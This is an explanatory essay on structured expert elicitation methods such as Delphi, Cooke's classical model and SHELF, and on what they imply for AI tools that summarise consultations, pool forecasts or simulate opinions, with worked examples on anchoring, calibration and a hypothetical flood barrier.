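# What structured expert elicitation teaches AI systems that aggregate human judgment

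## What expert elicitation is, and which AI systems do similar work

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining judgments from several people and combining them. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that existing data and models cannot determine, such as how often a reactor part will fail or how fast an ice sheet will melt. The people who answer are the panel, and the facilitator sets their questions and writes any feedback they receive. Some AI systems, called aggregation systems here, now do related work. They take in many people's judgments or opinions and return one summary, estimate or recommendation.

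The polar ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty in projections of sea level. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports the judgments of 22 experts at two workshops in 2018, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. Each expert estimated snow accumulation, ice flow into the sea and meltwater runoff for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under two warming scenarios and at four dates up to 2300. The analysts gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions with known answers. For warming of 5 °C, the combined judgment was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 90% range from 7 to 178 cm. For 2 °C, it was 26 cm, with a range from 3 to 81 cm. These ranges were wider than those from a similar exercise a few years earlier, although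 research had advanced in the meantime.

The AI case comes from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which between March and June 2025 asked the public 17 open questions about its plans for disability benefits. It received 47,983 responses. Of these, 14,763 answered the department's own questions, and nearly all the rest came from surveys in which a campaigning platform asked its own questions. According to the department's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), an AI tool named Consult drafted a long list of themes for each question. Officials then added, merged, split and rewrote themes, and Consult tagged each response with the themes it contained from the final list, producing a table of counts. One question asked how to improve health and care services for people who would lose a benefit called the Personal Independence Payment. The most common theme,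 in 3,500 of 8,411 responses, was that nobody should lose it.

Later measurements will show whether the ice-sheet panel was right, but the consultation cannot be checked this way because its respondents were mostly telling the government what they wanted. A summary of their views can be wrong only by miscounting or misstating them. Evidence about the accuracy of expert panels therefore applies more directly to some aggregation systems than to others. Both cases follow much the same steps, though: somebody frames the questions, decides who answers, collects the answers, perhaps shows people what others have said, and combines the results.

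### From Delphi to later protocols

The best-known early procedure is Delphi, which was developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates it to 1953, when he and his colleague Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds to RAND's earlier work on pooling opinions. Panel members fill in a questionnaire separately. The facilitator sends them a summary of the answers without names, and they may revise their own. After the last round, the facilitator takes a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. Delphi was meant to pool what many people know without a meeting, where the person who talks most tends to sway the result and members feel pressure to conform. A photograph from the RAND archive, which the operations research society INFORMS published as *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*,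 shows the participants in separate cubicles.

In the first Delphi study, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start and from 167 to 360 at the end, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Nobody could check whether the true number was within the narrower range. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first public account of the method.

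Researchers have long disputed whether Delphi makes answers more accurate as well as bringing them closer together. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers converge mainly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy also improved where he could check it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique".

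*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise expert judgment in 1975 and found large differences between the experts. Someone then had to decide how much to trust each expert. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) had already listed unequal weights as a possible refinement of Delphi. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, using questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Cooke set out the full method, the "classical model", in 1991. Analysts have since used it in volcanology, public health and investment banking, and the ice-sheet study also applies it.

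Colson and Cooke divide methods of combining expert judgments into behavioural ones, in which the experts interact, and mathematical ones, in which a formula combines their judgments. Two protocols mix private estimates with open discussion. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their own judgments, discuss them with a facilitator, and then settle on one distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold. IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also starts with private estimates and a discussion, but the experts then make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. Both protocols rest on the view that discussion is useful for sharing evidence and clearing up misread questions, provided the experts have committed to an answer beforehand.

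### Three kinds of aggregation system

Aggregation systems differ in what goes into them, and so in how far anyone can test them.

Some AI systems summarise what people have written, or mediate between them. One of these, Consult, was used on a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, more than 48,000 of them through four organised campaigns. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost about £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Consult is still being trialled. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027. PlanAI, which the University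 of Liverpool built with planners in Cambridge, is a similar tool for local government. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that it summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, where the manual work had taken 18.5 hours. Mediating systems, such as the Habermas Machine, also draft a text that the participants might all accept.

Other systems combine people's numerical forecasts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, users submit probabilities for future events, and software pools them into one running forecast. The pooling can be as simple as taking a median. These systems are distinctive because most of their questions eventually get an answer, which lets an operator score both the individuals and the pooled forecast. Few people who use expert judgment do any such scoring. Colson and Cooke mention the Good Judgment Project,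 a forecasting competition on world affairs that checked its participants over several years, as one of the few exceptions.

In the remaining kind of system, a language model answers in place of people. In the purest version, the model plays a whole population and no people are consulted. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version that is open to the public. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent then joins debates on its own initiative, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements of the group's position. Users can correct anything the agent has written, but they don't need to be present or know that a debate is under way. By May 2026 the platform had held 140 debates among 159 agents. Like the mediating systems, HABERMOLT produces a consensus statement, but the opinions that go into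 it may be a model's guesses.

### Anchoring, herding and calibration

Elicitation researchers have names for two ways in which judgments go wrong and for one quality that they look for in a judge.

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number or text seen beforehand. An engineer who is asked whether a pump will last more than 500 hours, and then asked to estimate its life, will tend to give an answer nearer to 500 than an engineer who is asked only for the estimate.

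Anchoring can also occur when people check a machine's work. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers read responses to the benefits consultation with Consult's tags already filled in, and changed the tags they thought were wrong. They left 73% of responses unchanged in the main phase, and spent a median of 19 seconds per response. On a scale where 1 means identical tags, Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. That may be true, but the comparison favours Consult, because two people who separately amend the same draft will often end up further from each other than either is from the draft. A group of reviewers starting from a blank form would have shown how much of the agreement was due to anchoring.

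Herding is moving towards other people's answers by more than the information in those answers justifies. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an election upset at 20%, learns that three colleagues say 60%, and moves to 55%, but all three colleagues based their answers only on the same newspaper column. Some movement was reasonable, since the column may contain real evidence, but the forecaster has counted that evidence three times. Herding is harder to spot than anchoring because other people's answers usually carry some information, and a sensible person should respond to them.

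Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a geologist gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true value. Colson and Cooke calculate that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more of the ten by chance with probability 0.07, and five or more with probability 0.002. Someone who knows little about a subject can still be well calibrated by giving suitably wide ranges, though those ranges aren't very useful.

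### Why averaging works, and when agreement hurts

Dalkey starts from the adage that two heads are better than one and points out that it is no law of nature: several heads hold at least as much misinformation as one, along with at least as much information. For averages, however, something close to a law does exist. Let the estimates be x₁ to xₙ, their mean m, and the true value T. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from that person to the group's mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

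xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over everybody. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The first term on the right becomes the variance of the estimates (the sum of squared deviations divided by n), and the last term is the same for everyone. Rearranged, the result is

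**group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates**

If three people estimate 80, 100 and 150 when the true value is 100, their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. Their mean estimate is 110, and the squared deviations from it are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average 866.7. The two averages differ by 100, which is the square of the group's error of 10.

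Since a variance is never negative, the mean can never do worse than the average member on this measure. Dalkey notes a similar guarantee for plain distance from the truth. The guarantee is modest because one member can still beat the group, as the second person in the example did by being exactly right. The identity doesn't help us find such a person beforehand.

When people revise their estimates after discussion or feedback, the estimates normally move closer together. This reduces the variance, which is subtracted from the average individual error to give the group's error. Revision therefore makes the group more accurate only if the average individual error falls by more than the variance does. The table shows three ways the same three people could revise their estimates.

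| What happens | Estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 80, 100, 150 | 966.7 | 866.7 | 100 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the truth | 90, 100, 125 | 241.7 | 216.7 | 25 |
| Everyone closes in on the group's mean | 105, 110, 115 | 116.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| The two lower members give most ground to the highest | 110, 115, 135 | 516.7 | 116.7 | 400 |

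When everyone moves toward the mean, the members look far more accurate individually, but the group's estimate is no better. The result in the last row is worse, because the group's error doubles from 10 to 20 even though the average individual error nearly halves. A facilitator who watched only the spread of answers would have preferred either of these outcomes to the one in which people learned something, because the estimates ended up closer together.

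The identity applies only where there is a true value, so it covers ice sheets and forecasts but not what the public wants from a benefits system. It is still a reason to be cautious about simulated panels that supply estimates. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic; in one debate, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. The study compared opinions, not estimates, and only 33 of them came from interviews. But if models' estimates are as alike as their written opinions, averaging many of them will remove little error.

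A facilitator can compute the variance of the experts' estimates as soon as they give them, but can't compute the error until the true answer is known, which sometimes takes decades. If the variance shrinks, the experts may be learning or may just be following one another. To tell which, the facilitator needs questions whose answers someone already knows.

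## Deciding what to ask and whom to ask

The question "Should the city build a flood barrier?" has no answer that anyone could later look up, because it mixes factual estimates with preferences, which no event could prove wrong. Two councillors may both vote no, one because she expects floods to be rare and the other because he thinks waterfront owners should pay for their own protection. New tide records might change her mind but not his, and a vote count wouldn't show that difference. The facilitator therefore has to separate the estimates from the preferences before anyone answers.

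### Splitting the barrier question

Each estimate in the left-hand column below has a value judgment beside it that the estimate cannot settle.

| Factual estimate | Value judgment |
|---|---|
| How often will the water at the harbour gauge pass 4 metres in the next 50 years? | How high a yearly chance of flooding is acceptable? |
| How many people would such a flood kill, with and without the barrier? | How much should the city spend to prevent one death? |
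| What will the barrier cost to build and run? | Should waterfront owners, all city taxpayers or the national government pay? |
| How much damage would it prevent in each decade? | How much should damage avoided in 50 years count against money spent today? |
| How much mudflat would the estuary lose? | How much protection would people give up to keep the mudflat? |

Suppose everyone agrees that the barrier would cost £600 million, last 50 years and cut the chance of a flood from 1% a year to 0.1%, and that a flood would cost £2 billion. The barrier would prevent an average of 0.009 × £2 billion = £18 million of damage a year, or £900 million over its life, so it looks worth building. But if the city discounts future savings at 3% a year, they are worth only about £463 million, which is less than the barrier would cost. People who accept every estimate can still disagree about how far to favour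 today's taxpayers over later residents. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) makes the same point about a firm choosing between investments. An analysis can give the odds of profit and of ruin, but the firm must still decide how much risk of ruin to accept.

Splitting also makes the factual part easier to answer. Curry (2015) quotes a volcanologist experienced in Cooke's method, who wrote that for a question as broad as the climate in 50 years, the method can handle small, specific parts and show where knowledge is missing. Flood engineers have worked this way. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) lists expert panels on the failure of movable water barriers and on the reliability of dike rings, the closed loops of dike that protect low-lying land.

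An analyst can test people on factual questions, so it makes sense to measure their calibration on those questions and to use performance weighting, which gives more influence to people with better scores. But no one can test whether an expert is right that waterfront owners should pay. An engineer who is well calibrated on storm surges has shown no special skill at deciding who should pay, so there is no good reason to give her extra influence over that decision.

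The case for equal voice is therefore stronger on value judgments. Cooke and Goossens object to equal representation on factual questions because it yields at most a political consensus, and because the number of experts on each side may depend on who funds their institutes. But to decide who should pay, the city needs a political consensus. It still has to choose a voting rule and decide who gets a voice, since a tenant on the flood plain has more at stake than a homeowner on the hill.

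### Delphi for value judgments

By the late 1960s organisations were using Delphi to set objectives, for instance by having members divide 100 points among them. Dalkey, however, had tested it only on questions of fact. He noticed that executives who have drawn up a list of objectives would hardly accept that any other list was just as good, so they seem to treat theirs as in some sense correct. If a correct answer did exist, the group's median would be at least as close to it as half the members were, just as with factual questions. Dalkey proposed three signs that such an answer might exist. Individual answers should cluster instead of scattering evenly or splitting into two camps, and they should move closer together after feedback. Two similar groups should also reach similar answers and revise them in the same direction.

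In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) looked for these signs in two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students listed and rated what mattered to them in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings generally had a single peak, the two groups' ratings correlated highly, and answers converged about as much as they had on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi is suitable for value judgments as well as factual ones.

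That seems too strong. Students at one university have a lot in common and may agree for that reason alone. Unlike waterfront owners, none of them stood to lose money from the result. Convergence is also weak evidence, because herding produces it too. Dalkey himself had mentioned some evidence that feedback hardly moves people when they say how they personally feel about a question.

In 1969, Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi, a version of Delphi that doesn't need a correct answer. *The Policy Delphi* (Turoff, 1975) describes it as a tool for issues on which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". It brings out the strongest opposing positions, with the evidence for each, for a decision-maker who wants to see the options before choosing. Ten to fifty people take part anonymously, often before a smaller committee meets. The facilitators set out the issue and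 the options, collect first positions, ask for the reasons behind any disagreement, have the panel assess those reasons, and ask about the options again.

Panel members rate each option's desirability and feasibility separately. They also rate how important each supporting argument is and how confident they are that it is valid. The scales have no midpoint, though anyone may decline to judge. A resident could rate the barrier very desirable but probably unworkable, while her neighbour hates the idea but thinks it would work perfectly. A single support score would put both of them in the middle. Turoff wanted facilitators to find out whether a disagreement came from missing information or conflicting interests, which is close to the distinction between facts and values.

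Advocates often begin by assuming that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will put them right. In Turoff's experience, they don't see until the third round that the other side also thinks it has a case, and they start to argue carefully only after that. A panel may even start in agreement and end in disagreement, which he regarded as a kind of education. He faulted an exercise in San Mateo County, California, in which about 80 residents voted on options for county government, because it never explored why they disagreed. A 1970 study of civil defence did ask for the best arguments on each side, and its panel wrote about eight times as much as it had been given to read. Turoff bases his case for the method on experience with exercises like these and offers no experiments. A language model can now condense a panel's writing cheaply, but a summary that left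 out the minority's arguments would defeat the purpose.

### Whether facts and values can be separated

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, accepts that facts and values differ but thinks it nearly impossible to separate them in practice. If you ask an expert on trucks whether you have time to cross the road before one arrives, the expert can't answer yes or no without both estimating the arrival time and weighing the harm of your being hit against the benefit of your getting across. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued similarly in 1953 that how much evidence we need before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so we should demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a belt buckle is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the harm depends on how people use the claim, since a broken buckle may kill a climber but would only embarrass a teacher.

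A natural answer is to ask the truck expert for a range of arrival times and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. Cooke's slides, *Expert Judgment*, recommend separating the scientific assessment of uncertainty from the decision in this way. But Winsberg, following Jeffrey, holds that even stating a probability involves a choice, because no agreed rule turns evidence into one number. A hydrologist has to choose which old storm records to trust, and she may favour the choice whose errors would kill fewer people. Winsberg thinks such preferences affect so many small decisions that scientists cannot list them for the public or get a list from the public to apply instead.

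Elicitation offers a partial check, because if the hydrologist habitually shades her estimates upwards for safety, too many true values will fall below her medians on the test questions. The check fails if she shades her answers only when lives are at stake. It also can't show whether the facilitator chose the right things to estimate. The table above, for example, includes mudflats but leaves out the view from the promenade. Winsberg's argument is a good reason for distrusting any claim that the factual column is free of values, but not for going back to the unsplit question, where experts would make even more of the value judgments unseen. He and Stephanie Harvard suggest involving the people affected in decisions about method. For the barrier, residents could amend the table before the experts see it.

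### Questions that a measurement could settle

Cooke and Goossens check whether a factual question is well posed by asking what measurement would answer it. The measurement may be too slow, costly or dangerous to carry out, but it must be physically possible. "How serious is the flood risk?" fails this test. A question that passes is "What will be the highest water level at the harbour gauge, in metres, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2056?", because the gauge's readings over that period would answer it.

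Cooke and Goossens distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what words mean. Cooke once illustrated ambiguity by asking a colleague how many legs a squizzel has and, when the colleague asked what a squizzel was, telling him to use his own idea of one. If one expert counts water over the quay as a flood and another counts only water in houses, their estimates will differ even if they agree about how the sea will behave, and the average will not apply to either definition.

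"Probability" needs the same kind of definition, and Cooke takes his from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person chooses between two lottery tickets with the same prize. One pays if the water passes 4 metres next year, and the other pays if a particular football team wins the cup. Their choice shows which event they think is more likely.

Experts often can't directly estimate the numbers a model needs. One model in Cooke and Goossens's nuclear work gave the sideways spread of a radioactive plume at distance x as axᵇ. Experts would struggle to estimate a directly, since even its unit depends on b, so the analysts asked how wide the plume would be at several distances and calculated a and b from the answers. Each question also has to state its assumptions, or one expert might assume 20 cm of sea-level rise and another 60 cm.

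Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, add that questions should use the form in which experts already think. Someone used to floods per century shouldn't have to answer in years between floods. Questions about small counts can also lead to impossible answers. Suppose an expert's middle estimate is that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower value is zero, but giving zero as the 5% quantile implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of reefs. The same would happen with barrier failures in ten closures, so it is better to ask for the rate over many closures. Hanea and Nane recommend a trial run in which one or two specialists comment on every question. Specialists who help write the test questions cannot then serve on the panel.

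### Choosing the panel

Dalkey measured the effect of group size by drawing groups at random from students' answers to almanac questions. The median's average error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried, and the medians of separate groups became more alike as the groups grew. He warned that the second result depends on random selection, and that small advisory bodies are probably never chosen at random.

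Some algebra shows why variety matters as well as size. Suppose each member's errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the mean of n answers is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each member's error has a variance (σ²) of 100 and the errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the average of ten members' estimates has an error variance of 37. Thirty members reduce it to about 32, and no panel size can bring it below 30. With a correlation of 0.1, ten members give 19. A flood panel that took all its hydrologists from one laboratory would gain little by inviting more from the same place.

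*Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* lists reputation, diversity of background, balance of views, interest and availability among the criteria for choosing experts. Cooke and Goossens point out that looking for people with no stake in the result is less useful, because experts have jobs and other financial interests, and would disagree even without them. For questions that span several disciplines, Hanea and Nane suggest considering separate panels, so that hydrologists would estimate water levels and structural engineers would estimate the chance that the gates stick. Dalkey tried selecting the students who rated their own answers or competence highest, but this subgroup was not more accurate than the whole group in any experiment. For a policy Delphi, Turoff wanted informed people from every side of the issue, plus a couple of devil's advocates.

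The organiser draws up the list, but the people on it can decline or drop out. Suppose seven engineers put the cost of the barrier at 300, 320, 350, 380, 400, 700 and 900 million pounds, and the two with the highest estimates drop out before the second round. The median falls from 380 to 350 and the range shrinks from 600 to 100, though nobody has changed their mind. In the introduction to the book that contains Turoff's chapter, Linstone and Turoff warn that when facilitators ignore disagreements, discouraged dissenters leave and the remaining consensus is artificial. An analyst can guard against mistaking dropout for agreement by measuring change only among people who answered both rounds, and by reporting the last answers of those who left.

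### Open consultations and the people who did not answer

With an invited panel, the organiser knows who refused and can test those who accepted. An open online consultation allows neither, but it can turn up facts and objections the organiser would not have thought to ask about. In the benefits consultation, many people rejected the premise of a question instead of answering it. The number of people who make a point is much less informative. Four campaigns supplied nearly all the responses to the water industry review, which shows how well the campaigns organised but not what share of the public agreed with them. For the barrier, the city could use an open consultation to collect arguments, a random sample of residents to measure how common each view is, and an expert panel for the factual estimates.

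Suppose 20,000 of the city's 500,000 adults respond, and 70% of them oppose the barrier. Those 14,000 opponents are 2.8% of all adults, so total opposition could be anywhere from 2.8%, if everyone who didn't reply supports the barrier, to 98.8%, if they all oppose it. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the 480,000 who didn't reply.

An aggregation system can help make that assumption explicit. It can find near-identical campaign letters and, if respondents give their age or housing status, compare the mix of respondents with the census. Suppose half of the city's adults rent but only a fifth of respondents do, and 60% of the renters and 30% of the owners who replied support the barrier. Raw support is 36%, and weighting the two groups equally raises it to 45%. The correction is right only if renters who didn't reply think like those who did. The responses can't show whether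 this is true, and the renters who replied may have been the ones with flooded basements.

A language model that writes replies for the missing renters also has to guess what they think, and readers may find the guess harder to spot in fluent prose than in a table of weights. The agents in HABERMOLT start with an interview and let users correct them, but someone who never responded has given the model nothing to work from. A model can usefully suggest arguments that nobody has raised, for the city to put to real residents, but it can't show whether people didn't reply because they were content, busy, distrustful or unaware of the consultation. To find out, the city would have to contact a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and it could use their answers to check the model's guesses.

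## Collecting first judgments without anchoring them

After settling the questions and the panel, a facilitator has to collect each person's answer without accidentally influencing it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that even an arbitrary number can shift people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel gave 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel gave 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

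Psychologists often measure this pull with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. Here the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchors, and 1 means their estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

Averaging a panel's estimates cannot remove this kind of error if everyone sees the same number. Suppose the unaided estimates of the experts on the flood barrier would average 5 metres for the highest water level of the next 30 years, and that this is correct. The briefing mentions a past record of 4 metres, and each expert's estimate moves 36% of the way towards it. The panel's mean then falls to 4.64 metres, whatever the panel's size.

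### What later studies found

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they asked participants to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before each estimate, participants received a number that was clearly too high or too low. All four questions produced anchoring in all 36 samples, and the gap between the high and low groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

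Those numbers came from the experimenters, though, so a participant could reasonably have taken them as hints, which isn't true of a number from a wheel of fortune. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the typical effect at 0.825 standard deviations but finds smaller or no effects when the number is random, measures something else or just happens to be in view. So the wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, used a relatively weak kind of anchor. A facilitator should worry less about stray page numbers than about official-looking figures in the same units as the estimate.

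Anchoring also affects what people say they would pay. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, finds a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported. In the barrier decision, a resident who has just read "£50 a year" may therefore put a different price on the mudflat than one who has seen no figure.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so their own partial results served as anchors. A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that the anchor affects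 what people recall. Someone who considers whether Chicago has more than five million people thinks of skyscrapers and crowded trains, and those memories then shape the estimate.

Both accounts have failed some tests. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. They would discard the current version of the model but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea. Other researchers have failed to replicate a key result supporting selective accessibility. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, reports results that fit adjustment or plain noise better than selective accessibility. In that experiment, mental load and extreme anchors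 strengthened anchoring, and people who felt they knew more about the subject showed less of it.

Debiasing measures reduced anchoring in the metastudy, but incentives and a page break between the anchor and the question did little or nothing. Warning people may not help either. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replication attempts, lists one that found evidence against any benefit from warning people about anchors they had produced themselves. The safest course for a facilitator is to withhold the anchor until people have answered.

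### Where anchors enter an elicitation

Anchors are hardest to avoid in the briefing, because a baseline can be real evidence. Experts usually receive a document explaining how to answer, why the questions are worded as they are and how the analyst will score their answers. Hanea and Nane note that some teams add background literature, and warn them to leave out anything that answers the test questions. A flood expert ought to know the gauge's past record, but the briefing could give the whole series of yearly maximum levels instead of singling out a level such as 4 metres, so that experts must decide for themselves which years matter.

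An example answer is easier to deal with. Instructions that show how to fill in the form with "lowest 3.5, highest 4.5, best guess 4" suggest an answer to the gauge question. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, introduced their format by asking what percentage of stuffed animals are teddy bears, and gave no answer. A worked example on an unrelated subject and in different units should also be fairly safe, because the meta-analysis found weaker effects for such anchors.

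Earlier questions can contain numbers too. An expert who has been asked "How often will the water pass 4 metres?" may use that number to answer "What will be the highest water level?", so the open question should come first. Earlier questions can also influence answers without containing numbers. In a classic survey, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had just said whether communist countries should admit American ones. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern with North Korea, although the effect was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

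People infer what is normal even from the answer options. Klein and colleagues also repeated an experiment on television viewing and found that fewer people reported watching for more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when the options started at two and a half hours. A city that asks residents about an acceptable flood tax, with options from "under £10" to "over £50", will probably get lower answers than one whose options start at £50.

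### Asking for the range before the best guess

Experts asked for a range tend to make it too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which a person starts from a best guess and adjusts too little in each direction to set the top and bottom of the range.

In one experiment, one group gave values for 24 quantities that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group saw the median values and judged the odds that each was too high. If the format made no difference, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events they had defined as 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group was underconfident, since events they called 34% likely happened 26%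 of the time. Putting the value in the question removed one anchor, but the value itself may have become another.

In SHELF and IDEA, the two discussion protocols described earlier, experts give their lower and upper limits before their best estimate. Imagining a very calm 30 years first, and then a very stormy 30 years, is meant to help them consider more evidence and avoid building the range around a favourite number.

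The four-step question adds a rating of confidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a three-point format. For the gauge, it would run:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the highest water level could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

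Like the four-step format, the three-point format asks for a low, a high and a best guess, but it fixes the confidence level in advance, for instance at 80%. In the four-step format, experts give a range and then state how confident they are in it. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were less overconfident when they assigned their own confidence level to a range than when they had to produce a range for a set level.

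Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies. Two asked 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts about rates of infectious disease, and the third asked 34 ecologists and biologists about populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). This was a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those involved different people and questions. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, the four-step format did better than the three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

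To compare experts who state different confidence levels, the analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common one. If B is the best guess, L and U the limits, C the stated confidence and S the level wanted, the usual rule is

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C  
upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert gives a range of 3.2 to 4.4 metres, with a best guess of 3.6 and 60% confidence, the rule multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by about 1.33, which gives an 80% range of about 3.07 to 4.67. The rule is crude because the multiplier should be about 1.52 for beliefs that follow a bell curve, so some of the overconfidence that remains after stretching could come from the rule itself.

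That comparison can't show whether the order helps, because both formats asked for the limits before the best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three online experiments, with 550 Canadians and Americans in the final analysis. Half gave a best guess and then a range with a confidence rating, and half gave the range and rating first. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head or the share of survey respondents who had recently stroked a cat.

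Whether people gave the range or the best guess first made no significant difference to the width of the ranges or to how often they contained the truth. Ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained it only 62% to 67% of the time. Best guesses were off by about 20 points on average when they came last and nearly 22 when they came first. Only one of the nine tests of this difference was significant, and Mandel and colleagues were sceptical of the method. Still, all nine differences favoured starting with the range, and the pooled effect was small but distinguishable from zero, at 0.285 standard deviations. The effect may be weak because people form a best guess as soon as they read the question, whichever box they fill in first.

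Asking for the range first adds no work if the analyst needs a range anyway, so it is a sensible default, but it won't fix overconfidence. A more demanding alternative is to divide all the possible values into intervals and ask the expert how likely each one is. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports that this worked better than the ordinary 90% range, and that people who had used it considered a broader range of values when they returned to the ordinary format. But the facilitator must choose where the intervals begin and end, and the television experiment is a reason to make them cover every possible value.

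### Numbers in a model's prompt

An aggregation system can contain anchors that no panel member sees. For example, a prompt may include an official cost estimate, a sample answer or the previous respondent's figure before the request for the model's own estimate.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on questions chosen to be unfamiliar to them. In one format, they first asked the model whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the number. In the other, they gave it an irrelevant remark, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114, before asking for the weight of a pelican. They put each question to a model 100 times under each condition. Depending on the model, 22% to 61% of questions showed clear anchoring, with small models the most affected and reasoning models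 the least. Qwen3 in its thinking mode was misled by irrelevant remarks on 5% of questions but by comparison questions on 33%. None of the remedies they tried removed the effect, but reasoning reduced it most.

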